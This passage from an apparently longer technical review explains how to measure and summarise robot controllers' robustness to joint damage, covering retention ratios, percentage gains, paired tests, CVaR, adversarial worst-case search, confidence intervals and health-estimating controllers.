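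In this test, the body-structured network had a lower return than the plain network, and its robots fell more often. It also did slightly worse on the intact robot, with a return of 32.58 against the plain network's 33.88.

After training on damage, it beat the plain network by every measure:

| Test after training on damage | Plain | Body-structured |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged robots: return | 19.98 | 22.40 |
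| Damaged robots: survival rate | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Damaged robots: speed error | 0.324 | 0.252 |
| Intact robot: return | 24.85 | 27.17 |
| Intact robot: speed error | 0.306 | 0.220 |

You and colleagues conclude that building the body's structure into the network helps mainly when the network has to learn to compensate for damage. The five larger units seem to matter, because the network with only joints and connections earned 18.61 on the damaged robots after the same training. The comparison with the graph network, which earned 15.35, is less clear because that network had only two layers for passing information between joints. The body-structured network had four, and the extra layers may have helped.

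The improvement in speed error on the intact robot is also uncertain. It varied by about 0.060 between the three training runs of the body-structured network, compared with 0.001 for the plain one, so perhaps only some runs escaped the cautious behaviour. The body-structured network's return improved to 27.17 but was still well below that of the plain network that had never trained on damage.

### Retention and loss

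The retention ratio compares a controller with itself:

retention ratio = score on the damaged robot ÷ score on the intact robot

The loss is the difference between the same two scores:

loss = score on the intact robot − score on the damaged robot

Both measures are better when a controller's performance changes little after damage, so they can improve because the controller got worse on the intact robot. The plain Go1 network retained 50 percent of its return after damage when trained only on the intact robot, and 80 percent when its training included damage. If its intact return had stayed at 33.88, the second figure would have been 59 percent. About 9 of the 30 percentage points therefore came from a higher return on the damaged robot, and the other 21 came from a lower return on the intact one.

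Weak controllers can have high retention ratios. Among the Go1 networks trained only on the intact robot, the graph network had the highest ratio, 53 percent, but the lowest return on the damaged robots.

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, found the same problem in a different field, the prediction of where road users will move next. They point out that a weak model may degrade little "simply because it had little to lose", and they therefore give each model two scores. Both are based on a ratio of errors:

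ratio = reference model's error ÷ tested model's error

A ratio above 1 means the tested model did better than the reference. For the quality score, the reference is a deliberately simple model that ignores the map and other road users. For the stability score, it is the same type of model trained and tested without the shift in conditions.

In one test, the simple model had a stability score of 0.954, compared with 0.824 for a more capable model called AutoBot. But AutoBot's quality score was 2.463, compared with 1 for the simple model. In unfamiliar scenes, the best of AutoBot's predictions missed the final position by an average of 3.3 metres, while the simple model's missed it by 12.8 metres. For a damaged robot, the simple reference could be a controller that does nothing.

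In the unseen-leg experiment, the retention ratios were about 4 percent for the fixed network and 43 percent for the plastic one, but the intact robot walked 553 units less with the plastic network. Over a mix of injured and intact episodes, the robot would walk farther on average with the fixed network unless it was injured in more than 59 percent of them. Someone who needed the robot to get home after an injury would still have good reason to choose the plastic network.

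Ratios of returns have a further weakness, because a return has no natural zero. For example, a controller that earns 30 points on the intact robot and 10 on the damaged one has a retention ratio of 33 percent. If the designers add a 20-point bonus for finishing an episode, and the robot finishes in both cases, the scores become 50 and 30 and the ratio rises to 60 percent, even though the robot walks exactly as it did before. The loss in points stays at 20, but it would double if the designers doubled every reward.

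### Percentage gains over a low score

Studies often report how much a new method improves on an old one as a percentage:

percentage gain = 100 × (new score − old score) ÷ old score

The percentage gain over an old score can be very large when the old score is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues, whose controller estimates the health of each joint, report a gain of 928 percent on the two-legged robot Cassie with six to eight damaged joints, where the return rose from 3.94 to 40.50. If the old controller's return had been 1.97, about two points lower, the gain would have been 1,956 percent.

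The improvement of 36.56 points is large, but Zhang and colleagues attribute the high percentage to the low starting score. Averaged over all damage conditions on flat ground, Cassie's return rose from 14.89 to 52.14, a slightly larger improvement in points but an increase of only 250 percent.

The percentage improvement on a task can also vary widely depending on the score used. A robot arm with damaged joints succeeded in stacking cubes in 12.2 percent of episodes under the old controller and 27.4 percent under the new one. The success rate rose by 15.2 percentage points, or 125 percent, while the return rose by only 11.2 percent.

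Percentages can also affect conclusions about severe damage. On Cassie, the gain grew from 42 percent with one or two damaged joints to 928 percent with six to eight, so the method seems to help most when the damage is worst. On the robot arm, Zhang and colleagues measured the gain in percentage points of success, and it shrank slightly, from 12.3 with one damaged joint to 10.8 with four. The robots and tasks also differ, so the choice of measure may not be the only reason for the opposite trends. Reporting both raw scores next to each percentage would make these comparisons easier.

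### Paired runs

Comparing average scores from separate runs mixes the effect of damage with luck, since some runs start from an easier pose or have an easier command. A paired test runs the same case with and without the change, and averages the differences:

paired change = average of (result with the change − result without it)

*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a large test for networks that control a simulated robot arm using camera images and written instructions. It contains 8,000 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair have the same task and starting state, and the second repeats the first one's actions exactly until the arm comes close to a chosen object. Then something changes in the second run only. For example, the target moves, the camera shifts, or an obstacle appears.

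*LIBERO-MAX* changes the robot's surroundings and camera images, not its body, so its results are not evidence about damage, but its method would work for damage. A simulator could save the state of a walking robot just before a knee motor fails, then run twice from that state, once with a working motor and once with a failed one.

The success rates of all 14 networks fell after the changes, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. The size of the drop is not enough to judge a controller, as two of the networks show.

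| Network | Success without the change | Success with it | Drop | Share of original successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 80.3% | 66.9% | 13.4 points | 20.8% |
| SmolVLA | 26.1% | 15.0% | 11.0 points | 56.1% |

SmolVLA had the smallest drop of all the networks, but with the damage it solved only 44 percent of the cases it had solved without it. It also solved 287 cases only with the damage. Its retention ratio includes these as if they were original successes, which raises it to 58 percent.

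A controller's success rate can stay almost the same after damage even if the controller fails in cases it would otherwise complete. These failures are visible only when results are compared case by case. A network called HiMem-WAM succeeded in 72.5 percent of 1,000 cases without a camera shift and 72.6 percent with one. With the shift, it failed in 66 cases where it had succeeded and succeeded in 67 where it had failed.

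A controller's success rate can depend on when a change occurs as well as on the change itself. The X-VLA network succeeded in 68.2 percent of cases with the original camera view, 12.4 percent when the view shifted partway through, and 1.3 percent when the view was shifted from the start. When the shift came partway through, the arm had often already made useful progress. Walking robots may show the opposite pattern, since damage in mid-stride is often harder to withstand.

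A paired change also can't show whether the task was still possible. Zhang, Jin and colleagues automatically checked that objects were visible and within reach, but had not finished a human review of whether each changed task could be completed. Some of the measured drop could therefore come from tasks no controller could complete.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a related test, includes faults closer to the robot itself, such as badly calibrated joints, delayed or repeated commands and a sudden shift in a joint's position. It doesn't vary physical properties such as mass, friction or stiffness, or weaken any motor. Its results show that networks with similar scores under normal conditions can perform very differently under a fault. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1 percent of normal runs and LingBot-VA in 98.5 percent. When the test altered the timing of control throughout a run, OpenVLA-OFT failed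 every time, while LingBot-VA succeeded in 86.7 percent of runs.

### Shortfall from a retrained reference

None of the measures so far separates a bad controller from a body that can no longer do the task. A controller retrained on the damaged body provides a reference for that:

shortfall = retrained controller's score − tested controller's score, both on the damaged robot

A small shortfall means that the tested controller performs nearly as well as one trained with the damage. The robot may still walk badly if both controllers perform badly.

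The measured shortfall in return depends on the reference network. For the plain Go1 network trained on the intact robot, it is 5.51 against the body-structured network trained on damage and 3.09 against the plain network trained on damage. The damaged robot may be capable of a higher return than either reference network achieves, so the true shortfall may be larger than 5.51.

Neither network is an ideal reference, because both were trained on other pairs of motors and had to handle many injuries. A controller trained for a single injury would probably do better on that injury. But if its training went badly, it could do worse than expected, which would make the tested controller look better by comparison.

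The Go1 shortfall reverses when measured by speed error. The plain network trained only on the intact robot had an error of 0.205 on the damaged robots, lower than the 0.324 and 0.252 of the two references. A reference is most reliable for the score its training maximised, which for these networks was return.

Some studies use a reference controller that has extra information instead of extra practice. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* compares its controller, which has to infer the physical conditions from the robot's movements, with a version that receives them directly from the simulator. The first lasted an average of 14.0 seconds before falling and the second 14.2, so having to infer the conditions made little difference. But both averages were well below the 20-second limit, and the comparison can't show whether a better controller would have lasted longer.

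Retraining also takes a long time when there are many damage conditions. *MorFiC* reports a training speed of roughly two hours for 400 million steps. At that speed, one laptop would need about five months to train a separate reference for each of the 1,782 Go1 conditions. It would be more practical to retrain for only a random sample of conditions, along with those in which the tested controller did worst.

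## Combining many damage conditions into one verdict

The Go1 test gives each controller one score for each of 1,782 damage conditions. To compare controllers, researchers reduce such scores to one or two numbers, and which controller looks better can depend on how they do this.

### Ten scores and several summaries

Suppose a controller is tested under ten damage conditions and scored in each from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (as good as on the intact robot). It scores 0.9 in seven of them and 0.6, 0.2 and 0 in the other three.

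| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (7 × 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0) ÷ 10 | 0.71 |
| Mean weighted by likelihood, if the worst injury accounts for half of all injuries | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (7.1 ÷ 9) | 0.39 |
| Worst case | lowest score | 0 |
| Mean of the worst fifth | (0.2 + 0) ÷ 2 | 0.10 |
| Share of conditions passed, with a threshold of 0.5 | 8 ÷ 10 | 0.80 |

The mean of the worst fraction is also known as conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For a fraction α of N conditions, it is

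CVaR = mean of the k lowest scores, where k = α × N, rounded up

One way to combine the scores is to average the worst k of them, where k is a fraction α of the total, rounded to a whole number. With α = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and with k = 1 it is the worst case. A value in between emphasizes the bad injuries without letting a single one decide the result. With few conditions, rounding changes the fraction noticeably. For example, the worst 5 percent of 32 values becomes the worst two, or 6.25 percent.

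A performance profile plots the share of scores above every possible threshold, so nobody has to choose one as the pass mark. In this example, 90 percent of the scores are above 0, 80 percent are above 0.2, 70 percent are above 0.6 and none are above 0.9. The area under this profile is 0.71, the same as the mean, but the profile also shows the failures.

If the conditions differ only in severity, the scores form a curve, and the area under it is another possible summary. For example, one controller might score 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent severity, while another scores 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. With straight lines between the points, the areas are almost equal, at 0.625 and 0.60, although the first controller copes perfectly with moderate damage and then fails completely.

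The area under the curve also corrects for unevenly spaced tests. Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, tested stair climbing by an undamaged four-legged robot at six difficulty settings, labelled 0, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. Their baseline controllers had a mean success rate of 86.7 percent. If the labels count as a numerical scale, the area corresponds to an average of 90.2 percent. This is higher than the plain mean because the harder settings are closer together, so the plain mean gives them extra weight. Their new training method raised the plain mean by 1.7 percentage points, with a gain of 0.01 points at the easiest setting and 4.7 at the hardest.

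### Rankings that reverse

In the unseen-leg experiment of Najarro and Risi, which trained both networks on two of three bodies, the choice of summary reverses the ranking.

| Summary over the three bodies | Fixed weights | Plastic |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 1,034 | 841 |
| Worst case | 68 | 452 |
| Bodies with at least 100 units | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Bodies with at least 1,200 units | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

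Two-thirds of the weight in this mean comes from bodies in the training set, so the mean mostly measures how well the networks control bodies they were trained on. Reporting separate averages for training and held-out bodies would avoid this problem.

Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024) found a similar reversal in a larger experiment, described in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*. They multiplied the torque at each joint of the simulated HalfCheetah by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, held constant for the whole episode. They chose the factors either at random or with a search for the most harmful set. The TD3+BC controller had learned only from recordings of a skilled controller, while the PPO controller had practised in the simulator.

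| Controller | Return, undisturbed | Return, random factors | Return, worst factors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 11,713 | 9,034 | 1,227 |
| PPO | 6,822 | 6,579 | 5,985 |

TD3+BC's return was 37 percent higher than PPO's with random factors but only about a fifth of PPO's with the worst factors found. When Ayabe and colleagues trained TD3+BC on recordings of a less skilled controller, its undisturbed return fell to 5,739, but its return under the worst factors found rose to 3,568. They attribute this to the wider range of situations in those recordings. The slower gait may also have been easier to sustain with the wrong torques.

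### Weighting injuries by likelihood

A plain mean gives every damage condition the same weight, however rare the damage is. In the Go2 tests by Zhang and colleagues, only 2.6 percent of the conditions involve damage to a single joint, and the average condition has almost five damaged joints. If each of the twelve joints had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, about 95 percent of damaged robots would have only one damaged joint.

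The controller's benefit depended on the number of damaged joints. On the Go2, it raised the return by 37 percent with one or two damaged joints and by 198 percent with six to eight. Someone who expects single failures would learn more from the first figure.

Zhang and colleagues also report that their controller beat the ordinary one in 94.3 percent of conditions on the Go2 and 84.2 percent on Cassie. The gain therefore did not come only from a few favourable conditions. The percentages don't show how large each win was or whether the winning controller could walk.

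Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016), in *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control*, weighted injuries by likelihood when choosing a gait for a six-legged robot. They assumed that each of the two front and two rear legs had a 10 percent chance of being too short and a 5 percent chance of being absent, independently of the other legs. With three possible states for each of four legs, there are 3⁴ = 81 configurations. They gave each configuration a weight equal to its probability:

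weighted mean = p₁ × score₁ + p₂ × score₂ + … + p₈₁ × score₈₁

The probabilities differ greatly from equal weights.

| Damaged legs | Configurations | Weight in a plain mean | Weight by likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.2% | 52.2% |
| 1 | 8 | 9.9% | 36.8% |
| 2 | 24 | 29.6% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 32 | 39.5% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 16 | 19.8% | 0.05% |

Robots with three or four damaged legs make up 59 percent of the plain mean but only 1.2 percent of the weighted one.

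Rare damage conditions can still dominate a weighted mean if they lower the score enough. In this task, the robot scored zero if it failed to cross a finish line within five seconds, and otherwise 100 points plus 50 times its speed in metres per second. An extra 0.1 m/s added 5 points, while a failure lowered the score by more than 100. A gait that was 0.1 m/s faster would therefore lose its advantage if it failed in an additional 4 percent or so of cases.

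Random tests rarely include such cases, and each simulation took considerable computing time. Paul and colleagues' method, ALOQ, fits a statistical model that predicts the return for every pair of gait and injury, with an estimate of the uncertainty. ALOQ picks a promising gait, then simulates the injury that would most reduce the uncertainty about that gait's weighted mean. It found a gait with a much higher weighted mean than the one found by a version that drew injuries at random.

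In another test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target, and too much torque could break a joint. A controller tuned to the single most likely level of joint friction had a cost below 20 in 67.1 percent of episodes, compared with 61.3 percent for ALOQ's controller. But it also had a cost of 70 or more in 4.2 percent of episodes, compared with 0.2 percent for ALOQ's, and its average cost was higher, at 28.76 compared with 19.82.

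When scores have narrow limits, weighting them by each injury's probability gives rare injuries almost no effect on the mean. If every score is between 0 and 1, an injury with a 1 percent probability can change the weighted mean by at most 0.01, even if the robot fails completely. A weighted mean also requires failure rates, and the 10 and 5 percent rates used for the six-legged robot were assumptions.

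When reliable probabilities aren't available, it helps to try several sets of weights. Ovinnikov and colleagues did this for rough terrain, again with an undamaged robot. The ranking stayed the same under all three weightings, but their method's lead over the strongest alternative depended heavily on the weights. It was 0.16 percentage points when every difficulty level had equal weight, 1.38 with weights proportional to the level, and 0.50 with weights proportional to the level squared.

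### Searching for the worst case

There can be too many possible injuries to test them all, so researchers have written programs that search for the worst one. *Fault-Aware Robust Control via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) used a greedy search to choose which joints to damage. The program damages each joint alone to find the one that lowers the score most. With that joint still damaged, it tries each of the others as a second, and so on. Choosing four joints out of twelve this way takes 42 tests, compared with 495 to test every combination of four.

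They used the search mainly to pick difficult cases for training. To evaluate the results, they tested pairs of damaged joints and put the success rates in a matrix. For example, the entry in row 3, column 7 is the success rate with joints 3 and 7 damaged. For a three-fingered hand that turned a valve, the ordinary controller depended heavily on joints 3 to 8, while damage to joints 0 to 2 had little effect. The matrix shows this pattern, which an average over all the pairs would hide.

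Motors can also go wrong without stopping completely. Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022), in *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, searched for the most harmful constant change in each joint's torque, up to 50 percent in either direction. They compared random search, a method that follows the slope of the score, and differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate changes and builds new ones by the formula

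new candidate = most harmful so far + F × (candidate A − candidate B)

Here A and B are two randomly chosen members of the population and F is a random number between 0.5 and 1. The program mixes the new candidate with an existing one and keeps the result if it lowers the robot's return at least as much as the existing one. With equal computing time, differential evolution found the most harmful changes for the Ant. A test that only weakened motors would have missed these changes, because they strengthened the motors of the leg that the Ant mainly used for walking. The leg then pushed the Ant upwards too hard and made it fall.

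None of the three methods found a change that did much harm to a simulated humanoid, and Otomo and colleagues concluded that the humanoid was robust. *Adversarial Body Shape Search for Legged Robots* (Azakami, Kera and Kawamoto, 2022), published by the same laboratory in the same year, searched for harmful changes in body shape. Changing the length or thickness of the humanoid's body parts by as little as 1 percent reduced its return considerably, and changes of up to 10 percent reduced it almost to zero. The two studies trained their networks with different rewards, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that robustness to one kind of fault may not extend to another.

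A neural network that reacts to the robot can also do the search. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained such a network, the adversary, to make a simulated ANYmal robot fall by pushing its trunk with up to 100 newtons forwards, backwards or sideways. Four standard tests with pushes of the same strength produced no falls in 1,000 trials, but the adversary made the robot fall every time. The team also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the robot with joysticks. Three succeeded, the fastest in an average of 4 seconds, while a restricted version of the adversary took 1.38 seconds.

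A second controller, which had proved very reliable in an underground robotics competition, was harder to defeat. Bad user commands, errors in the robot's measured tilt and heading, and pushes on its feet did not topple it individually within the permitted limits, but any two together did. On the real robot, bad commands combined with orientation errors of up to 3 degrees also defeated the controller, but it withstood the attack when the errors were at most 2 degrees. Shi and colleagues propose measuring robustness by the smallest disturbance that causes a fall. In damage tests, the equivalent would be the mildest damage that makes a controller fail.

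The adversary's goal also affected which failures it found. When Shi and colleagues rewarded it for lowering the robot's ordinary walking reward, it made the robot follow commands badly but not fall. It did cause falls when rewarded for them. A search for the conditions that most reduce return can therefore miss the conditions that make the robot fall.

These experiments disturbed an intact robot. More recent work trains adversaries whose disturbances more closely resemble damage. *Keep on Going* (2025) trains an adversary against a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints. The adversary can scale the joint torques and the motors' stiffness and braking constants, and it can distort the sensor readings.

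Other recent work looks for many different failures instead of one. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) collects varied terrains on which two-legged and four-legged robots fail. A similar search over damage conditions could look for the most harmful fault in each leg, which would be more useful to an engineer than many variations of the same knee failure.

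A biased search can even estimate how often failures happen. Uesato and colleagues, whose simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, trained a network to predict which starting poses would lead to a fall. Since the finished controller failed too rarely to provide enough examples, they used falls from earlier stages of its training. For the median of five controllers, this search needed 33 episodes to find a fall instead of 110,000. To estimate the overall failure rate, they corrected for the biased choice of poses:

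weight of an episode = normal probability of its starting pose ÷ probability of choosing it in the search

If the search picks a pose a hundred times too often, each pick counts one-hundredth as much. This works only if every pose that can cause a fall has some chance of being picked.

### Why a search gives only a bound

A search tests only some of the possible conditions, so it may miss the worst one:

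lowest score found ≥ lowest score that exists

The lowest score found in a search is an upper bound on the true worst-case score, because the search may miss more harmful damage conditions. A search can therefore prove that a controller has a weakness, but not that it is safe.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their greedy search can miss the worst combination. Suppose losing joint A alone lowers the success rate to 0.5, while losing B or C alone lowers it only to 0.8. The search keeps A, tests it with B and with C, and finds a success rate of 0.4 for each pair. If B and C are the left and right versions of the same joint, losing both might lower the success rate to 0.1, but the search never tests that pair.

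Limits on the search can have the same effect. In one experiment, Shi and colleagues let an adversary push the robot sideways in only one direction, then retrained the controller to withstand those pushes. A new adversary that could push in both directions toppled the robot again, mainly by pushing in the direction the first could not use.

The search for the worst injury must use the same effort for every controller being compared. Otherwise, a controller may appear more robust because its search was shorter. The set of permitted injuries must also exclude any that no controller could overcome, such as losing all four legs, because they would give every controller a worst-case score of zero. For this reason, Yang and colleagues excluded joint angles that made the task impossible.

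Random error can make the worst measured score too low. The study ran ten trials for each of the 36 pairs of joints in a nine-joint hand. If the true success rate were 80 percent for every pair, there would be about a 70 percent chance of at least one pair succeeding five times or fewer. The worst-scoring pair needs a fresh set of trials before anyone concludes that it is especially dangerous.

### Training runs and test episodes

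Two kinds of random variation affect a robustness score. A trained network's performance varies between episodes, and retraining with a different random seed (the number that determines the random choices in training) produces a different network. Running more test episodes reduces uncertainty about one network, but only more training runs can show how reliably the training method works.

Najarro and Risi report a score of 452 ± 95 for the plastic network, where 95 is the standard deviation between episodes. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average is much narrower, about 433 to 471, but it applies only to that one trained network. *NoTVLA* (2025), a study of robot arms, reports the same limitation in its own results, which come from many trials of a single trained network.

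For several training runs, *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) recommends reporting a confidence interval for the mean:

interval = mean ± 1.96 × standard deviation ÷ √(number of runs)

The factor of 1.96 is too small for a 95% confidence interval when there are only a few runs. It should be about 2.57 for six runs and about 4.30 for three, and the difference can affect the conclusion. Ovinnikov and colleagues compared two ways of choosing risky conditions for extra practice, one based on average predicted risk and the other on the worst predicted outcomes. Over six pairs of runs, the second had a success rate 2.66 points higher, with a standard deviation of 2.96. A factor of 1.96 gives an interval of 0.3 to 5.0 points, which suggests a real advantage, but 2.57 gives −0.4 to 5.8, which leaves open the possibility of no advantage. Ovinnikov and colleagues also caution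 against a strong conclusion.

Small numbers of test episodes cause similar problems. For success rates, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples than adding and subtracting a multiple of the standard error:

interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96. Eight successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate between 49 and 94 percent. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 72 percent, whereas the simpler method would give an uncertainty of zero.

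Current guidance is therefore to run far more than ten trials. *RoboLab* (2026) and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) both recommend about 100 for each success rate, which gives a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a true success rate of 60 percent from one of 70 percent takes about 356 independent trials per controller, at the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

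Sequential tests can reduce the number of trials by checking results as they arrive and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. *Physical AI* describes one that saved up to 32 percent of trials, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to graded scores. These tests account for the repeated checking. Stopping an ordinary test as soon as one controller is ahead would too often declare that controller better when it isn't.

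An average over many damage conditions is more precise than the score for any one of them. With 1,000 conditions and ten episodes each, the overall success rate could be accurate to about one percentage point, while individual scores could be off by 30 points. But running more episodes of one condition doesn't show how a controller handles other conditions. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* makes a similar point that evidence a robot can handle unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of trials. Najarro and Risi's 100 episodes all used the same unseen leg injury, so they provide only one example of how the networks handle unseen injuries.

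*Physical AI* also relays a recommendation to use the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. This is useful when averaging over training runs, because one unusual run can distort the average, but when averaging across injuries it discards the failures a robustness test is supposed to find. For the ten scores at the start of this section, the interquartile mean is 0.87, higher than the ordinary mean of 0.71.

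### When no robot falls

A test with no failures still leaves some uncertainty about the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives a simple rule:

upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

In hardware tests by Ovinnikov and colleagues, a robot trained with their method climbed and descended a staircase 50 times without hitting its lower legs on the steps. Its true collision rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, but that is far below the older controller's 33 collisions in 50 trials. *SafeMind* (2026) reports no failures in 200 trials for each of four severe disturbances, including a strong push and a sudden loss of grip. The true failure rate for each disturbance could still be as high as about 1.5 percent.

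Confirming a very low failure rate takes many trials. To show that a humanoid falls less than once in 110,000 episodes, Uesato and colleagues would need about 330,000 episodes without a fall, more than the 300,000 they used to train it.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and have the same mix of conditions as the situations of interest. If the network's weights are fixed and the simulation has no randomness, 1,000 identical runs count as only one trial. The ANYmal robot never fell in 1,000 trials with standard pushes, so the rule puts its failure rate below about 0.3 percent for pushes of that kind. The rule gives no limit for pushes chosen by an adversary, which toppled the same robot every time.

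## Training on damage and estimating the fault

Designers can prepare a controller for a wider range of damage without giving it practice trials after the damage occurs. One way is to train the network on many kinds of damage, so that it learns commands that work reasonably well for all of them. Another is to have the network estimate the current damage from its recent commands and the robot's responses, and choose commands to suit it. Most recent methods do both, because the network needs examples of damage to learn how to estimate it.

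### Compromise and adjustment

The one-number robot shows why an estimate can help. Its tilt x follows the rule next x = 1.2x + h × u, where h is the motor's health and u is the command. With the command u = −k × x, the tilt changes by a factor of 1.2 − hk at every step, and the robot recovers if this factor lies between −1 and 1:

0.2 < h × k < 2.2

Balancing the intact robot (h = 1) requires k to be below 2.2, so no single value of k can also balance a robot whose motor health is below 0.2 ÷ 2.2, or about 9 percent. Training on damage can find a good compromise, but it can't remove this limit. A controller with an estimate of h can strengthen its commands as the motor weakens, for example with u = −(0.8 ÷ h) × x.

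| Rule | Factor at h = 1 | Factor at h = 0.2 | Factor at h = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: u = −0.8x | 0.40 | 1.04 | 1.16 |
| Compromise: u = −2x | −0.80 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Adjusted to h | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The compromise rule keeps the robot balanced at one-fifth strength, but it makes the intact robot worse. The intact robot's tilt now switches sides and shrinks by only 20 percent at each step, instead of shrinking by 60 percent. Damage training similarly made the intact Go1 follow commands less closely. The adjusted rule avoids this problem as long as the motor can carry out the larger commands. It also works with rough estimates; the robot fails only if the estimate is more than four times the motor's true health or less than about 36 percent of it.

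### Choosing injuries for training

Severe damage can make it hard for a network to learn to walk at all, so some methods introduce it gradually. Gravina and colleagues start each faulty joint at 25 percent of its commanded torque. After each episode in which the robot follows its commands well enough and doesn't fall, the program lowers that figure by 1.25 percentage points, so a joint needs 20 successful episodes to reach zero. The reward for stepping in rhythm also ignores the faulty leg, so the controller can lift the leg or lean on it.

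*Multi-Task Learning of Active Fault-Tolerant Controller for Leg Failures in Quadruped robots* avoids the compromise by training three partly separate controllers, for healthy legs, limp joints and locked joints. The controllers share their first layers, and a small network selects one by monitoring the joints. The robot, SOLO8, has only two motors per leg, and each fault affects both motors of one leg. It learned to step normally with healthy legs, hop on three legs when the fourth was limp, and walk with a wiggle when it was locked. The method also worked on the physical robot. But someone has to list the kinds of fault in advance, and a motor at half strength fits none of the three categories well.

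### Estimating the health of each joint

Zhang and colleagues replace such categories with a health estimate from 0 to 1 for each joint. At every step, a network called HealthNet receives the last ten observations and commands, plus the current observation. At the Go1's fifty steps a second, this history would cover a fifth of a second. HealthNet combines these inputs into one long list and passes it through several layers, the last of which keeps each joint's estimate between 0 and 1.

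The controller then receives a longer input than usual:

controller input = current observation + estimated health of every joint

On the Go2, this adds twelve numbers. The controller issues its commands, and the simulator multiplies them by the true health values. The new commands and the resulting observation then enter the history for the next estimate.

The simulator sets the true health values, so they are available as correct answers during training:

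health loss = average over joints of (estimated health − true health)²

If the true values for three joints are 1, 0.5 and 0 and the estimates are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, the loss is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01) ÷ 3 = 0.02. HealthNet and the controller train together on a combined loss:

total loss = actor loss + λ_v × value loss + λ_h × health loss

The actor loss favours commands that lead to higher rewards. The value loss improves the forecasts of future reward that training relies on. The constants λ_v and λ_h set the weight of each part of the loss. Even during training, the controller receives only the estimates, so it has to learn to work with their errors. After training, it no longer needs the true values.

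The history contains evidence of a joint's health only if the controller has recently used that joint, because a dead joint looks much like a healthy one when neither receives a command. Zhang and colleagues plot HealthNet's estimates against the true values for three joints in one run, but they give no overall figure for its accuracy.

### Three controllers on the same damage

The joint-health study compares the full method with two other controllers. The nominal controller was trained only on the intact robot. The damage-trained controller was trained with the same injuries, network size and amount of training as the full method, but without HealthNet or health estimates. The scores below are returns for the walking robots and success rates for the arm, averaged over all damage conditions and three training runs.

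| Task | Nominal | Damage-trained | Health-estimating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, flat ground | 12.37 | 18.22 | 36.07 |
| Go2, rough ground | 18.01 | 20.46 | 27.88 |
| Cassie, flat ground | 14.89 | 16.86 | 52.14 |
| Cassie, rough ground | 16.94 | 20.57 | 38.29 |
| Walker, walking | 633.46 | 642.37 | 775.99 |
| Walker, running backwards | 184.20 | 239.38 | 317.52 |
| Arm, stacking cubes | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |

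On flat ground, damage training alone accounted for about a quarter of the Go2's total gain, and the rest came with the health estimates. The share from damage training alone was 5 percent on Cassie and 41 percent on the Walker running backwards. For stacking cubes, damage training without the estimates was slightly worse than no damage training.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the health estimates, though. The damage-trained controller also lacks the ten-step history, so some of the benefit may come from having any memory at all. A fairer comparison would give that controller the same history without restricting how it uses it.

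Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time. They report the scores as percentages of the full method's performance but don't specify which tasks the scores cover.

| Version | Performance |
|---|---|
| Full method | 100% |
| One overall health number instead of one per joint | 82.3% |
| Health estimates not given to the controller | 74.6% |
| No damage in training | 70.1% |
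| No HealthNet | 65.4% |

The version with a single health number is the most informative, because its estimate also comes from the history. Its lower score suggests that identifying which joints are weak helps more than knowing only how badly damaged the robot is overall. The low score without damage in training also makes sense, since HealthNet would have seen only healthy joints. The difference between the versions at 74.6 and 65.4 percent is less clear, because in both the controller receives only the current observation.

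Zhang and colleagues ran all of these tests in simulation and leave physical robots to future work. They do not describe any damage that they kept out of training, so the results show that the method handles a wide range of damage, but not that it can handle new kinds. They also give no scores for the intact Go2 or Cassie, so it is unknown whether the method worsens normal walking.

### How much history an estimate needs

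An earlier study measured how the accuracy of a diagnosis depends on the length of the history. Verma, Nair and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots*, used two kinds of injury, a jammed joint and a missing lower leg, on at most two legs at once. For a robot with n legs, the number of cases, including the intact robot, is

1 + 2n + 4 × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

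There are 33 damage cases for the Ant and 73 for a six-legged robot. To diagnose the damage, a program simulates an intact robot alongside the damaged one, from the same starting state, and subtracts one robot's sensor readings from the other's. An LSTM then classifies the series of differences.

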